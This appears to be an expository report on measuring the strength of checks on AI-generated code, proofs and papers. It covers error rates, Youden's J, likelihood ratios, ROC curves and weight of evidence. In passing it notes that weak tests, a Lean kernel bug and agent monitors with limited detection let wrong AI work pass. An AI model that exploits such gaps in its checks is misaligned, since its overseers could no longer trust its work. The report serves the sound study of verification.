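# Measuring the Strength of Verification for AI-Generated Work

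## What is being measured when a check is called strong?

When an AI system writes a program, a proof or a research paper, somebody has to decide whether to accept it. A *check*, or verifier, is any procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work. The *author* is the AI system that produced the work. Some checks accept nearly everything and others reject half of the good work, so anyone who relies on a verdict wants to know how far to trust it. Researchers measure the strength of a check in several ways, and different measures can rank the same two checks differently. All of the measures start from how often a check accepts work it should reject and how often it rejects work it should accept.

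### The kinds of check

The usual check on code is a set of tests, which run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models, works this way. Each problem comes from an issue that the developers of an open-source project had already fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model is given the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and must produce a patch, which is a change to the code. One group of tests fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. Another group passes before and after the fix, and is meant to catch patches that break something else. The check accepts a patch only if every test passes.

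Proof checkers for mathematics include Lean, a language in which every step of a proof must be explicit enough for a computer to verify. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, and Lean accepted it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a second program confirmed that the statement at the top of the proof was Fermat's Last Theorem. That step matters because a proof checker only certifies that a proof establishes its formal statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, points out that the formal statement may not express the problem the mathematician had in mind.

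A proof checker is not quite perfect even at checking proofs. Lean's release notes (2026) record the repair of a bug that let its core program accept a proof of a false statement. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, someone had already published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture in number theory, and the "disproof" depended on the bug.

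When no tests or formal proofs exist, a second AI model can read and judge the work. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had one model propose results in economic theory and told another, from a different company, to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims. The test covered only one problem and one pair of models, so it shows that an AI judge can catch such errors, but not how often it does.

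The evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) reports that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have made it into the project, even after an adjustment for inconsistency among the reviewers. The adjustment was needed because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before.

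### The four outcomes

Suppose there is an *answer key*, a trusted record of which pieces of work are correct. Each verdict then has one of four outcomes. The check is right when it accepts correct work or rejects wrong work. Its two possible errors are accepting wrong work (a *false acceptance*) and rejecting correct work (a *false rejection*).

Both kinds of mistake occur in tests of code. OpenAI gives an example of false rejection in which the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. False acceptance happens when the tests don't cover part of the requested feature and an incomplete patch passes.

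Three quantities describe the situation:

- The *true acceptance rate*, *t*, is the share of correct work that the check accepts.
- The *false acceptance rate*, *f*, is the share of wrong work that the check accepts. The rest of the wrong work, 1 − *f*, is the *detection rate*.
- The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of the author's work that is correct before any check.

In probability notation, *t* = P(accept | correct), *f* = P(accept | wrong) and *p* = P(correct). *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, defines the same three quantities (with "completeness" for *t*) and applies them to both proof checkers and test suites.

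An invented example makes this easier to handle. Check A accepts 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work. Give it 1,000 pieces of work, half of them correct:

| | Check A accepts | Check A rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Wrong work | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 525 | 475 | 1,000 |

Each rate uses only one row of the table. *t* is 475 out of 500 and *f* is 50 out of 500. If the author improved and 900 of the 1,000 pieces were correct, the counts would change but *t* and *f* would not, provided that the work in each row stayed the same sort of work. (It often doesn't, as will become clear below.)

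The rates are also averages in another sense, because some checks do not always give the same verdict on the same input. *Veritas* (2026) ran an AI judge that scores answers on 500 tasks twice on identical input, at the setting meant to remove randomness. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of the 500 tasks.

All of this depends on the answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming exercises, are wrong. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the official checks of 267 tasks before using them as a key, and had to throw out 45 of the tasks. They threw out 35 of those because a program counted skipped tests as passed.

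A check's errors are harder to see when the check is also the answer key. A benchmark like SWE-bench Verified scores models by its tests, so errors in those tests stay hidden until someone compares them with a better key. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used AI agents and experienced engineers to review a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some of the tests were too strict and others too lax.

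### Two meanings of "false positive"

Most research papers call the two mistakes "false positives" and "false negatives", but these terms have two opposite meanings. For Gupta and Joshi, a false positive is an incorrect answer that the check rewards. For Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, it is a valid claim that a critic flags as an error. Both usages are sensible, because a positive result is an approval when the check's job is to approve work and an alarm when its job is to find errors. But a "false-positive rate of 10%" means that bad work gets through in Gupta and Joshi's usage and that good work gets held up in Gutiérrez's. The rest of this report uses *false acceptance* and *false rejection*, which avoid this ambiguity.

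The share of wrong work that a check accepts, *f*, also differs from the share of accepted work that is wrong. Check A makes 50 false acceptances, which is 10% of the wrong work but 9.5% of the accepted work (50 out of 525). The two figures are close only because half the work was correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 pieces were correct, check A would accept 95 correct pieces and 90 wrong ones. Its *f* would still be 10%, but nearly half of the accepted work would be wrong.

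*KernelAudit* (2026), a study of programs that validate AI-written code for graphics processors, distinguishes two error rates by name. Both count wrong code that a validator accepted, but the "false-accept rate" is a share of all accepted code and the "miss rate" is a share of all wrong code. On one pool of code, the false-accept rate ranged from 49.7% to 63.8% across validators, and the miss rate ranged from 43.2% to 80.5%.

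In other sources, readers have to check the definition. METR uses "false positive rate" in connection with a share of the patches that passed the tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the false-positive rate is the share of a reviewer's flags that are clearly false. This differs from both *f* and the share of correct work that the reviewer rejects.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and found that one in five "solved" patches from the 30 top-ranked coding agents was wrong. This figure is the share of accepted patches that were wrong. Calculating *f* for the original tests would also require knowing how many wrong patches they rejected.

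### Why accuracy is not enough

The obvious way to score a check is by its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. In terms of the three rates,

accuracy = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

Check A gets 475 + 450 = 925 verdicts right out of 1,000, or 92.5%. A second check with the error rates swapped accepts 90% of correct work and 5% of wrong work. It gets 450 + 475 = 925 right, so its accuracy is also 92.5%, even though it lets 25 wrong pieces through and Check A lets 50 through.

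*Verification Mirage* (2026) studied AI models that verify answers to questions about medical images. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was incorrect than when it was correct. A single error rate would not have shown that the main problem was accepting incorrect answers.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate, and it can rank a useless check above a useful one. A check that accepts everything has an accuracy equal to *p*. If 95% of the author's work is correct, that check scores 95%, while check A, which catches nine errors out of ten, scores 94.75%. Accepting everything scores higher than check A whenever *p* is above 18/19, or about 94.7%.

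Conversely, when most work is wrong, a check can score well by rejecting everything. Yin and colleagues had 19 AI models write checks for 222 tasks, then ran these checks on 1,566 correct solutions and 3,427 wrong ones. Rejecting every solution would have produced the right verdict 69% of the time. Some of the checks did reject every solution to their task, usually because they demanded something the task did not require. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, such checks accounted for 88% to 96% of all false rejections, depending on the model. They would have a perfect score if judged only by the wrong work they catch, so the study reports acceptance of correct work and rejection of wrong work separately.

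### Why the same check can be strong and weak

So *t* and *f* describe a check better than accuracy does, but they are not intrinsic properties of the check.

A reviewer's *f*, the share of wrong papers it passes, depends on which errors the papers contain. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. All of the systems missed the same seven errors, each of which was a deletion of information rather than an inserted mistake. A reviewer might miss 1% of arithmetic slips and 80% of omissions. If a tenth of the wrong papers contain omissions and the rest contain slips, its *f* is about 9%. If half contain omissions and half contain slips, the same reviewer's *f* is about 40%.

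A check's strength also depends on the author of the work. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with an AI verifier that had no reference answer to compare with. Its detection rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the author got stronger, so *f* rose from 32% to 83%. A plausible reason is that a stronger author's wrong answers are harder to tell from correct ones. The verifier also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A rate measured on last year's model may therefore be a poor estimate for this year's, especially if the author adapts to the check.

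Finally, what counts as a strong check depends on how its verdict is used. A company that puts AI-written code straight into a payment system will care mostly about false acceptances, since nobody looks at the code again. A laboratory searching for a rare discovery has more reason to worry about false rejections, because a valid candidate that the check rejects is lost, while an invalid one that it accepts takes up some of an expert's time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers this case, where human experts read whatever the check accepts and valid solutions are scarce. It proposes first capping the share of valid solutions that the check may reject, then filtering out as much invalid work as possible within that limit.

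To see how much this matters, compare check A with a stricter invented check. Check B accepts only 60% of correct work, but it also accepts only 1% of wrong work. On the same 1,000 pieces, half of them correct:

| | Correct work accepted | Correct work rejected | Wrong work accepted | Wrong work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 475 | 25 | 50 | 450 |
| Check B | 300 | 200 | 5 | 495 |

Real checks differ in the same direction, but less sharply. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, checks written by the model GPT-5.6-terra accepted 56.5% of correct solutions and rejected 96.3% of wrong ones, while checks written by Kimi K3 accepted 70.2% and rejected 83.2%.

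Which of the two invented checks is stronger depends on the measure. Check A scores higher on accuracy (92.5% versus 79.5%) and on Youden's J (*t* minus *f*). Check B scores higher on the share of accepted work that is correct (98.4% versus 90.5%) and on the likelihood ratio (*t* divided by *f*).

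## Which error rates describe a check, and when do they disagree?

A check that only accepts or rejects has two rates, *t* and *f*, and anyone comparing checks would rather have one number. There are several ways to turn the two rates into one, and each of them loses something different. These are the usual ones, worked out for the two invented checks (A accepts 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work, B accepts 60% and 1%):

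| Measure | Formula | Check A | Check B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 1 − *f* | 90% | 99% | Correct work that the check rejects |
| Youden's J | *t* − *f* | 0.85 | 0.59 | The base rate, and which mistake is more common |
| Balanced accuracy | (*t* + 1 − *f*) / 2 | 92.5% | 79.5% | The same things as J |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | *t* / *f* | 9.5 | 60 | The base rate, and how much work passes |
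| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | (1 − *t*) / (1 − *f*) | 0.056 | 0.40 | The base rate, and how much work fails |
| Precision of acceptance, at *p* = 0.5 | *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) | 90.5% | 98.4% | Correct work that the check rejects |

The statistician William Youden proposed J in 1950 for rating medical tests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct work that a check accepts and the share of wrong work that it rejects. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks checks in the same order as J.

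A likelihood ratio describes a single verdict. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a commentary on medical screening, define one ratio for each of a test's two results. A ratio of 1 means that the result carries no information. An acceptance by check B is much stronger evidence than an acceptance by check A, because it multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 60 rather than 9.5. But a rejection by B is weaker evidence. It divides those odds by only about 2.5, compared with 18 for A, because B rejects so much good work.

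### From a verdict to a probability

The probability that a piece of accepted work is correct follows from Bayes' rule.

Of everything the author produces, a share *p* × *t* is correct and passes the check, and a share (1 − *p*) × *f* is wrong and passes. Together these make up all the accepted work, so

P(correct | accept) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

P(wrong | accept) = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

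Dividing the probability of "correct" by the probability of "wrong" gives the odds. The denominators are the same and cancel, which leaves

odds after acceptance = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f* = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Aksu recently applied this rule to AI pipelines in which one component proposes answers and another filters them. The proof requires only that the verifier's errors are independent of the author's, given whether the work is correct. In practice, *t* and *f* have to hold for the work this particular author produces. One check can then multiply the odds by at most *t*/*f*, however good or bad the author is.

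The formula for P(correct | accept) is the precision of acceptance. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses it for AI models that check other models' solutions, with the solver's accuracy in the place of *p*. For the invented checks it gives:

| Base rate *p* | Precision, check A | Precision, check B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 90.5% | 98.4% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 38% |

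These figures follow from the odds rule. At *p* = 0.05, the odds before the check are 1 to 19. Check A multiplies them by 9.5, giving odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. Check B multiplies them by 60, giving odds of about 3.2 to 1, or 76%.

Precision varies greatly with the base rate, but the order of the two checks never changes, because the base rate is the same for both. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared tools that look for fabricated citations in scientific papers and found that their ranking by precision stayed essentially fixed as the share of fabricated citations varied from 1% to 5%. Precision here is the precision of a rejection, meaning the share of flagged citations that are fabricated. The ranking therefore depends on the share of fabricated citations each tool flags divided by the share of genuine ones it flags. If 2% of citations are fabricated, only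 about 16% of the flags raised by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independently developed tools, are correct. This is because the model flagged 5% of the genuine citations, and there are 49 genuine citations for every fabricated one.

This is also why precision measured on a test set rarely carries over to real use. Grunau and Linn point out that a study of 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it has a disease rate of 50% only because the researchers chose those numbers. Test sets for AI checks have the same problem. It is safer to take *t* and *f* from the test set and *p* from the work the check will be used on, then calculate precision from those.

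### Why J and the likelihood ratio disagree

Replacing check A with check B lowers *t* by 35 percentage points and *f* by 9. J, which is *t* − *f*, therefore falls by 26 points, so it ranks A higher. The likelihood ratio, *t*/*f*, is about six times higher for B, because *t* falls by a factor of only 1.6 while *f* falls by a factor of 10.

When *f* is already small, the likelihood ratio depends mostly on *f*. If check B accepted 0.5% of wrong work instead of 1%, its ratio would double from 60 to 120, while its J would rise only from 0.59 to 0.595. Raising its *t* from 60% to 100%, with *f* still at 1%, would only increase the ratio to 100.

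The measures always agree when one check accepts more correct work and less wrong work than the other. When one check is better on *t* and the other on *f*, the measures may or may not agree. Gupta and Joshi report an AI verifier that accepted 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones, and a scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 60.8% and 2.0%, close to check B's rates. The stricter model scores higher on both J (0.59 against 0.50) and the ratio (30 against 2.5). The comparison is loose because the two were tested on different answers.

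In other cases the ranking changes a lot. Yin and colleagues ranked 19 models that write checks by 100 × J. GPT-6-astra came first, with a J of 0.62. Ranked by likelihood ratio instead, it falls to third place with 12.5, behind GPT-5.6-terra with 15.3. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro moves much further, from sixteenth place to fourth. Its checks accepted only 27.4% of correct solutions, but they also rejected 95.4% of wrong ones, for a ratio of 6.0. Kimi K3, third on J, has a ratio of 4.2. (These ratios count a missing verdict on wrong work as an acceptance, so the true ones may be somewhat higher.)

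An acceptance from one of Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro's checks is fairly good evidence that the work is correct, but its checks don't accept most correct work, so it would be odd to conclude that it writes some of the best checks. The likelihood ratio penalizes this only through *t*. In the extreme case, a check that accepts one in a thousand correct pieces and no incorrect ones has an infinite ratio.

The ranking of citation checkers also depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6% of the fabricated citations and 15.4% of the genuine ones, for a J of 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% and 5.0%, for a J of 0.43. But Gemini's flags are more often right, since the ratio of its two rates is 9.5, against 5.9 for Claude. An editor with little time to follow up flags might prefer Gemini, while one who mainly wants to catch fabrications would prefer Claude. Kim and colleagues say that ranking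 by detection can make sense, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how much time reviewers have.

### Putting a price on the two mistakes

Suppose a false acceptance costs *C*<sub>FA</sub> and a false rejection costs *C*<sub>FR</sub>. The expected cost of mistakes per piece of work is then

*p* × (1 − *t*) × *C*<sub>FR</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*<sub>FA</sub>.

On 1,000 pieces, half of them correct, check B makes 175 more false rejections than check A and 45 fewer false acceptances. B is therefore the better check if a false acceptance does more than 175/45, or about 3.9, times as much harm as a false rejection. This break-even point depends on the base rate *p*, the share of pieces that are correct. At *p* = 0.05, most of the work is wrong, so B is better if a false acceptance does more than about a fifth as much harm as a false rejection. At *p* = 0.9, a false acceptance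 would have to do more than 35 times as much harm.

J gives equal weight to the two error *rates*. People often say, as Youden did in 1950, that it weighs the two mistakes equally, but Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that equal weight on the rates amounts to equal costs only when the base rate *p* is 0.5. In the cost formula, the two rates get the same weight when *p* × *C*<sub>FR</sub> equals (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FA</sub>. At *p* = 0.05, choosing the check with the highest J therefore means treating a lost correct piece as 19 times as bad as an accepted wrong one. That may suit a laboratory looking for a rare discovery, but it's a strange assumption for a company that deploys AI-written code without looking at it again. Smits objects only to using J by default, and notes that a rough idea of which mistake matters more is often enough to do better.

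In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it, the share of errors the reviewers missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of good recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, that change is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false rejection.

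Someone who acts on accepted work without checking it again needs to know the precision of acceptance at their own base rate, or the likelihood ratio if they don't know the base rate. If losing rejected work would be a serious loss, *t* matters as well. Expected cost is the only one of these measures that takes everything into account, but it also requires the most information.

### Choosing an AI judge

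J is easier to justify when a check is used to compare authors. Laboratories often use an AI judge to estimate how often each of several models gets things right. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that this judge should be chosen by J, or equivalently by balanced accuracy.

Their argument is short. If a share *x* of a model's answers is correct, the judge accepts a share

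*y* = *t* × *x* + *f* × (1 − *x*) = *f* + J × *x*.

A check therefore shrinks the difference in accuracy between two models to J times its true size. If 50% of one model's answers and 60% of another's are correct, check A accepts 52.5% and 61% of their answers, a gap of 8.5 points. Check B accepts 30.5% and 36.4%, a gap of 5.9 points.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest accuracy and 61.7% for the judge with the highest F1, a common combination of precision and detection.

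This supports J for ranking models, which is what the simulation tested, but even there J gives only the size of the gap, not the random noise around it. Suppose 5% of one model's answers are correct and 6% of another's. The gap is still wider with check A, but most of the answers A accepts are now wrong, and these add noise. Telling the two models apart takes about one and a half times as many answers with check A as with check B, despite A's higher J.

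The argument also depends on the judge having the same *t* and *f* for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, its J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics the gap was smaller (0.52 and 0.40). The standard correction for a judge's mistakes subtracts *f* from the share of answers the judge accepts and then divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error. In the biology case, applying one set of error rates to both models led to a confident but reversed conclusion about which was better.

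Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find in *Rate or Fate?* that the sign of J determines whether a model improves or gets worse during training.

### Checks that give a score

Many checks produce a score, and work passes if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold lets through more correct work and more wrong work. Plotting *t* against *f* for every possible threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the check accepts nothing, and ends in the top right corner, where it accepts everything. If a check guesses at random, its curve lies on the diagonal between those corners.

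On this plot, J is a point's height above the diagonal, and the likelihood ratio is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the point. Check A is higher above the diagonal than check B, so it has the larger J. Check B is close to the left edge, where the line is steep, so its likelihood ratio is high.

The *area under the curve* summarises a check's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct piece of work gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong piece, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which studies ways to detect faulty tool use by language models, prefers it for comparing models because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Smits recommends it for the early development of a test, before anyone knows the base rate or how much each kind of error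 matters.

A related measure, *d′* ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception. It needs only one pair of rates, but it makes an assumption about the scores. The scores of correct work and of wrong work should each follow a bell curve, with the same spread. *d′* is then the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the formulas. With *z* as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and acceptance as the response of interest,

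*d′* = *z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*) and *c* = −½ × (*z*(*t*) + *z*(*f*)).

The number *c* is the *criterion*, which describes where the threshold lies. A positive *c* means a strict check.

Check A has a *d′* of 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93, and check B has 0.253 + 2.326 = 2.58. Their criteria are −0.18 and 1.04. So the checks are fairly similar in how well they separate correct from wrong work, and differ mainly in how strict they are. If A gives a score and the bell-curve assumption holds, A would still accept about 73% of correct work with its threshold raised until *f* falls to 1%. It would then match check B's detection rate and beat it on every other measure in the first table.

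Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that nobody can test this assumption with accept-or-reject verdicts alone, and that equal spread is especially doubtful. When the assumption fails, *d′* changes with the threshold. They also note that subtracting one rate from the other, as J does, mixes the ability to discriminate with strictness. Check A's J would drop from 0.85 to about 0.72 after the change of threshold, though its *d′* would stay the same.

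The assumption seems to hold roughly for language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tried to bias models towards one answer or the other and found that this mainly moved the criterion. *d′* still shifted by 0.14 on average, and the shift was larger than chance would explain in 28 of 72 comparisons. In the restaurant experiment, the accuracy of the AI reviewers fell from 0.80 to 0.70 as the accounts grew more detailed, while *d′* stayed between 2.25 and 2.68. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reviewers had become more suspicious but no less able, which calls for recalibration rather than a better model. However, the reviewers caught 99% to 100% of the errors throughout, and at such extremes *d′* depends partly on the correction that keeps it finite, so the evidence for constant ability is a bit weaker than it looks.

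The area under the curve can mislead because it includes thresholds nobody would use. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested seven detectors of AI-written text. On one task, a detector had an area of 0.89 but caught fewer than 20% of the AI-written texts when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of human ones. A low rate is not too surprising, since under the bell-curve assumption an area of 0.89 corresponds to catching only about 28% at that threshold. Two detectors can also have the same area but perform differently at the thresholds people would use, as *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) found for such detectors.

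Monitors for AI agents can also miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed, even with a higher area under the curve. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity. One had an area of 0.957 but caught only 64% of its targets when false alarms were limited to 5%, short of the 80% requirement set before the study.

Tufts and colleagues therefore want the standard measure to be the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. One objection is that choosing 1% or 5% is arbitrary. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) uses a compromise, the average detection rate across false-positive rates from 0% to 5%, calculated by rescaling the area under that part of the curve.

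Which error rate to limit depends on which mistake does more harm. A text detector's false positive can lead to a student being wrongly accused of cheating, so these studies limit the share of good work flagged. For code that goes live without further review, *f* is the rate to limit, and the useful figure is the share of correct work that still passes when *f* is 1% or less. That figure is 60% for Check B, and Check A doesn't have one unless it gives a score.

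## How much information does a verdict carry?

An acceptance by check B multiplies the odds that a piece of work is correct by 60, and a rejection by check A divides them by 18. The logarithms of these factors are easier to compare and combine, because they turn multiplication into addition. Statisticians call the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the *weight of evidence*. In base 2, its unit is the bit. One bit of evidence in favour of a piece of work doubles the odds that it is correct, and one bit against halves them.

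### Turing's unit of evidence

Alan Turing used this measure in his codebreaking in 1940 and 1941. *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979), written by the statistician who assisted him, explains that Turing named his unit, the *ban*, after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' score sheets were printed. A ban of evidence multiplies the odds by ten, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. Turing did not know that the philosopher Charles Peirce had written about "weight of evidence" in 1878.

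*The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, illustrates the method with a man who may have died of heart failure. In Turing's made-up figures, two thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, against a quarter of other men, so the man's dying in bed multiplies the odds of heart failure by 8/3, or 4.3 decibans. His father's death from heart failure adds 3.8 decibans and his ground-floor bedroom adds 10, for a total of 18.1. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the starting odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The final score is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 that he died of heart failure.

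The addition is only valid if the three facts are independent among men who died of heart failure, and also among men who didn't. If very ill men tend both to move their beds downstairs and to die in them, adding the scores counts some of the evidence twice. Adding the scores of two checks that share a weakness has the same problem.

In a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, Good argues that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is essentially the only suitable measure. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) lists the requirements behind this argument. The measure should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. Together with the prior probability, it should determine the final probability. The weights of successive pieces of evidence should sum to their combined weight. Only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio meets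 all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit.

For the two invented checks (A accepts 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work, B accepts 60% and 1%), the weights are:

| Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 9.5 | 3.2 bits |
| A rejects | 0.056 | −4.2 bits |
| B accepts | 60 | 5.9 bits |
| B rejects | 0.40 | −1.3 bits |

The base-2 logarithm of the odds after a check equals the logarithm of the odds before it plus the verdict's weight from the table. For example, odds of 1 to 19 are −4.2 bits, and an acceptance by B raises them to about +1.7 bits, or 3.2 to 1.

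### What a verdict is worth on average

B's acceptances carry more evidence than A's, but its rejections carry less. Which check is more informative overall depends on how often each verdict occurs. *Mutual information*, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, takes this into account by measuring how much a verdict reduces uncertainty about correctness on average.

If a piece of work has probability *q* of being correct, the uncertainty (or *entropy*) is

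*H*(*q*) = −*q* log<sub>2</sub> *q* − (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*).

It is 1 bit when *q* is 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. Mutual information is *H*(*p*), the uncertainty before the check, minus the average uncertainty after it. With half the work correct:

| Verdict | How often | Share correct afterwards | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 52.5% | 90.5% | 0.45 bits |
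| A rejects | 47.5% | 5.3% | 0.30 bits |
| B accepts | 30.5% | 98.4% | 0.12 bits |
| B rejects | 69.5% | 28.8% | 0.87 bits |

Check A leaves 0.38 bits of uncertainty on average, so its verdict carries 0.62 bits of information. Check B leaves 0.64 bits, so its verdict carries 0.36. An acceptance by B leaves little uncertainty, but B rejects more than two thirds of the work, and a rejection leaves the reader almost as uncertain as before.

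B's acceptance can weigh 5.9 bits even though there was only 1 bit of uncertainty to remove, because the two kinds of bit measure different things. Weight of evidence counts how many times the odds double, which has no upper limit, while uncertainty about a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1 bit.

Weight of evidence depends only on *t* and *f*. Mutual information also depends on the base rate:

| Base rate *p* | Uncertainty before | Information from A | Information from B |
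|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.27 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.62 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.028 bits | 0.028 bits |

So a figure in bits per verdict means little without its base rate, which can even change how the two checks rank. They give equal information per verdict when 1% of the work is correct, and B gives slightly more when correct work is rarer.

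Mutual information also doesn't account for the cost of errors, so a company that loses a lot of money on each false acceptance should prefer B at *p* = 0.5, despite its lower score.

### The information ceiling

B catches up with A at low base rates because, when correct work is rare, mutual information is roughly *p* times the average gain in log-odds on correct work, and that average is nearly the same for both checks. On a correct piece, A has a 95% chance of raising the log-odds by 3.2 bits and a 5% chance of lowering them by 4.2, for an average gain of 2.9 bits. B has a 60% chance of raising them by 5.9 and a 40% chance of lowering them by 1.3, for an average gain of 3.0. On wrong work A does much better, lowering the log-odds by 3.4 bits on average, compared with 1.2 for B.

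The average gain on correct work has a general formula. If *P*(*w*) is the probability of verdict *w* on correct work and *Q*(*w*) its probability on wrong work, the average gain is

Σ *P*(*w*) × log<sub>2</sub>(*P*(*w*)/*Q*(*w*)),

with the sum running over all possible verdicts. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of *P* from *Q*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Aksu proves the equality in one step. Each verdict changes the log-odds by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and averaging those changes over the verdicts that correct work receives gives the formula. Turing had used the same average to judge in advance whether a codebreaking procedure was worth running, and had noted that it is never negative. Evidence may mislead in a particular case, but on average it favours the truth.

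Aksu's description of the divergence as a ceiling on what one check can do holds for the average over both verdicts, but not for a single verdict. An acceptance from check B gains 5.9 bits, compared with an average of 3.0 bits on correct work. Good warns against relying on the average alone when designing an experiment, because the spread matters too. For example, 40% of check B's verdicts on correct work count as evidence against that work.

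The *data-processing inequality* sets a stricter limit. If a check computes its verdict from some evidence, such as a program and its test results, the verdict contains no more information about correctness than the evidence does. Someone who already has the evidence learns nothing new about correctness from the verdict, because the verdict depends on correctness only through the evidence. The evidence and verdict together are therefore exactly as informative as the evidence alone, and the verdict by itself can't be more informative than the two together.

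It follows, as Aksu points out, that a chain of checks based on the same evidence can't lead to a more reliable decision than the best possible use of that evidence. If three AI reviewers read an experiment summary that omits the failed runs, a fourth reviewer reading the same summary won't find them, but one who opens the raw data might.

However, the inequality is less restrictive than it looks because it ignores the effort of extracting information. The full text of a formal proof determines whether the proof is valid, so in principle the evidence contains all the information needed to judge it. An AI judge that reads the proof badly extracts far less than that, and a second reading may well find something it missed. The inequality is a practical limit only when the evidence is incomplete or a check has already extracted most of the information in it.

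### Pass or fail against a graded score

Turning a score into a pass or a fail is a form of processing, so it can lose information but cannot add it. Suppose a check gives three grades. Correct work gets "good" 60% of the time, "doubtful" 35% and "bad" 5%. Wrong work gets these grades 1%, 9% and 90% of the time. Accepting only "good" work gives check B, and accepting "doubtful" work as well gives check A.

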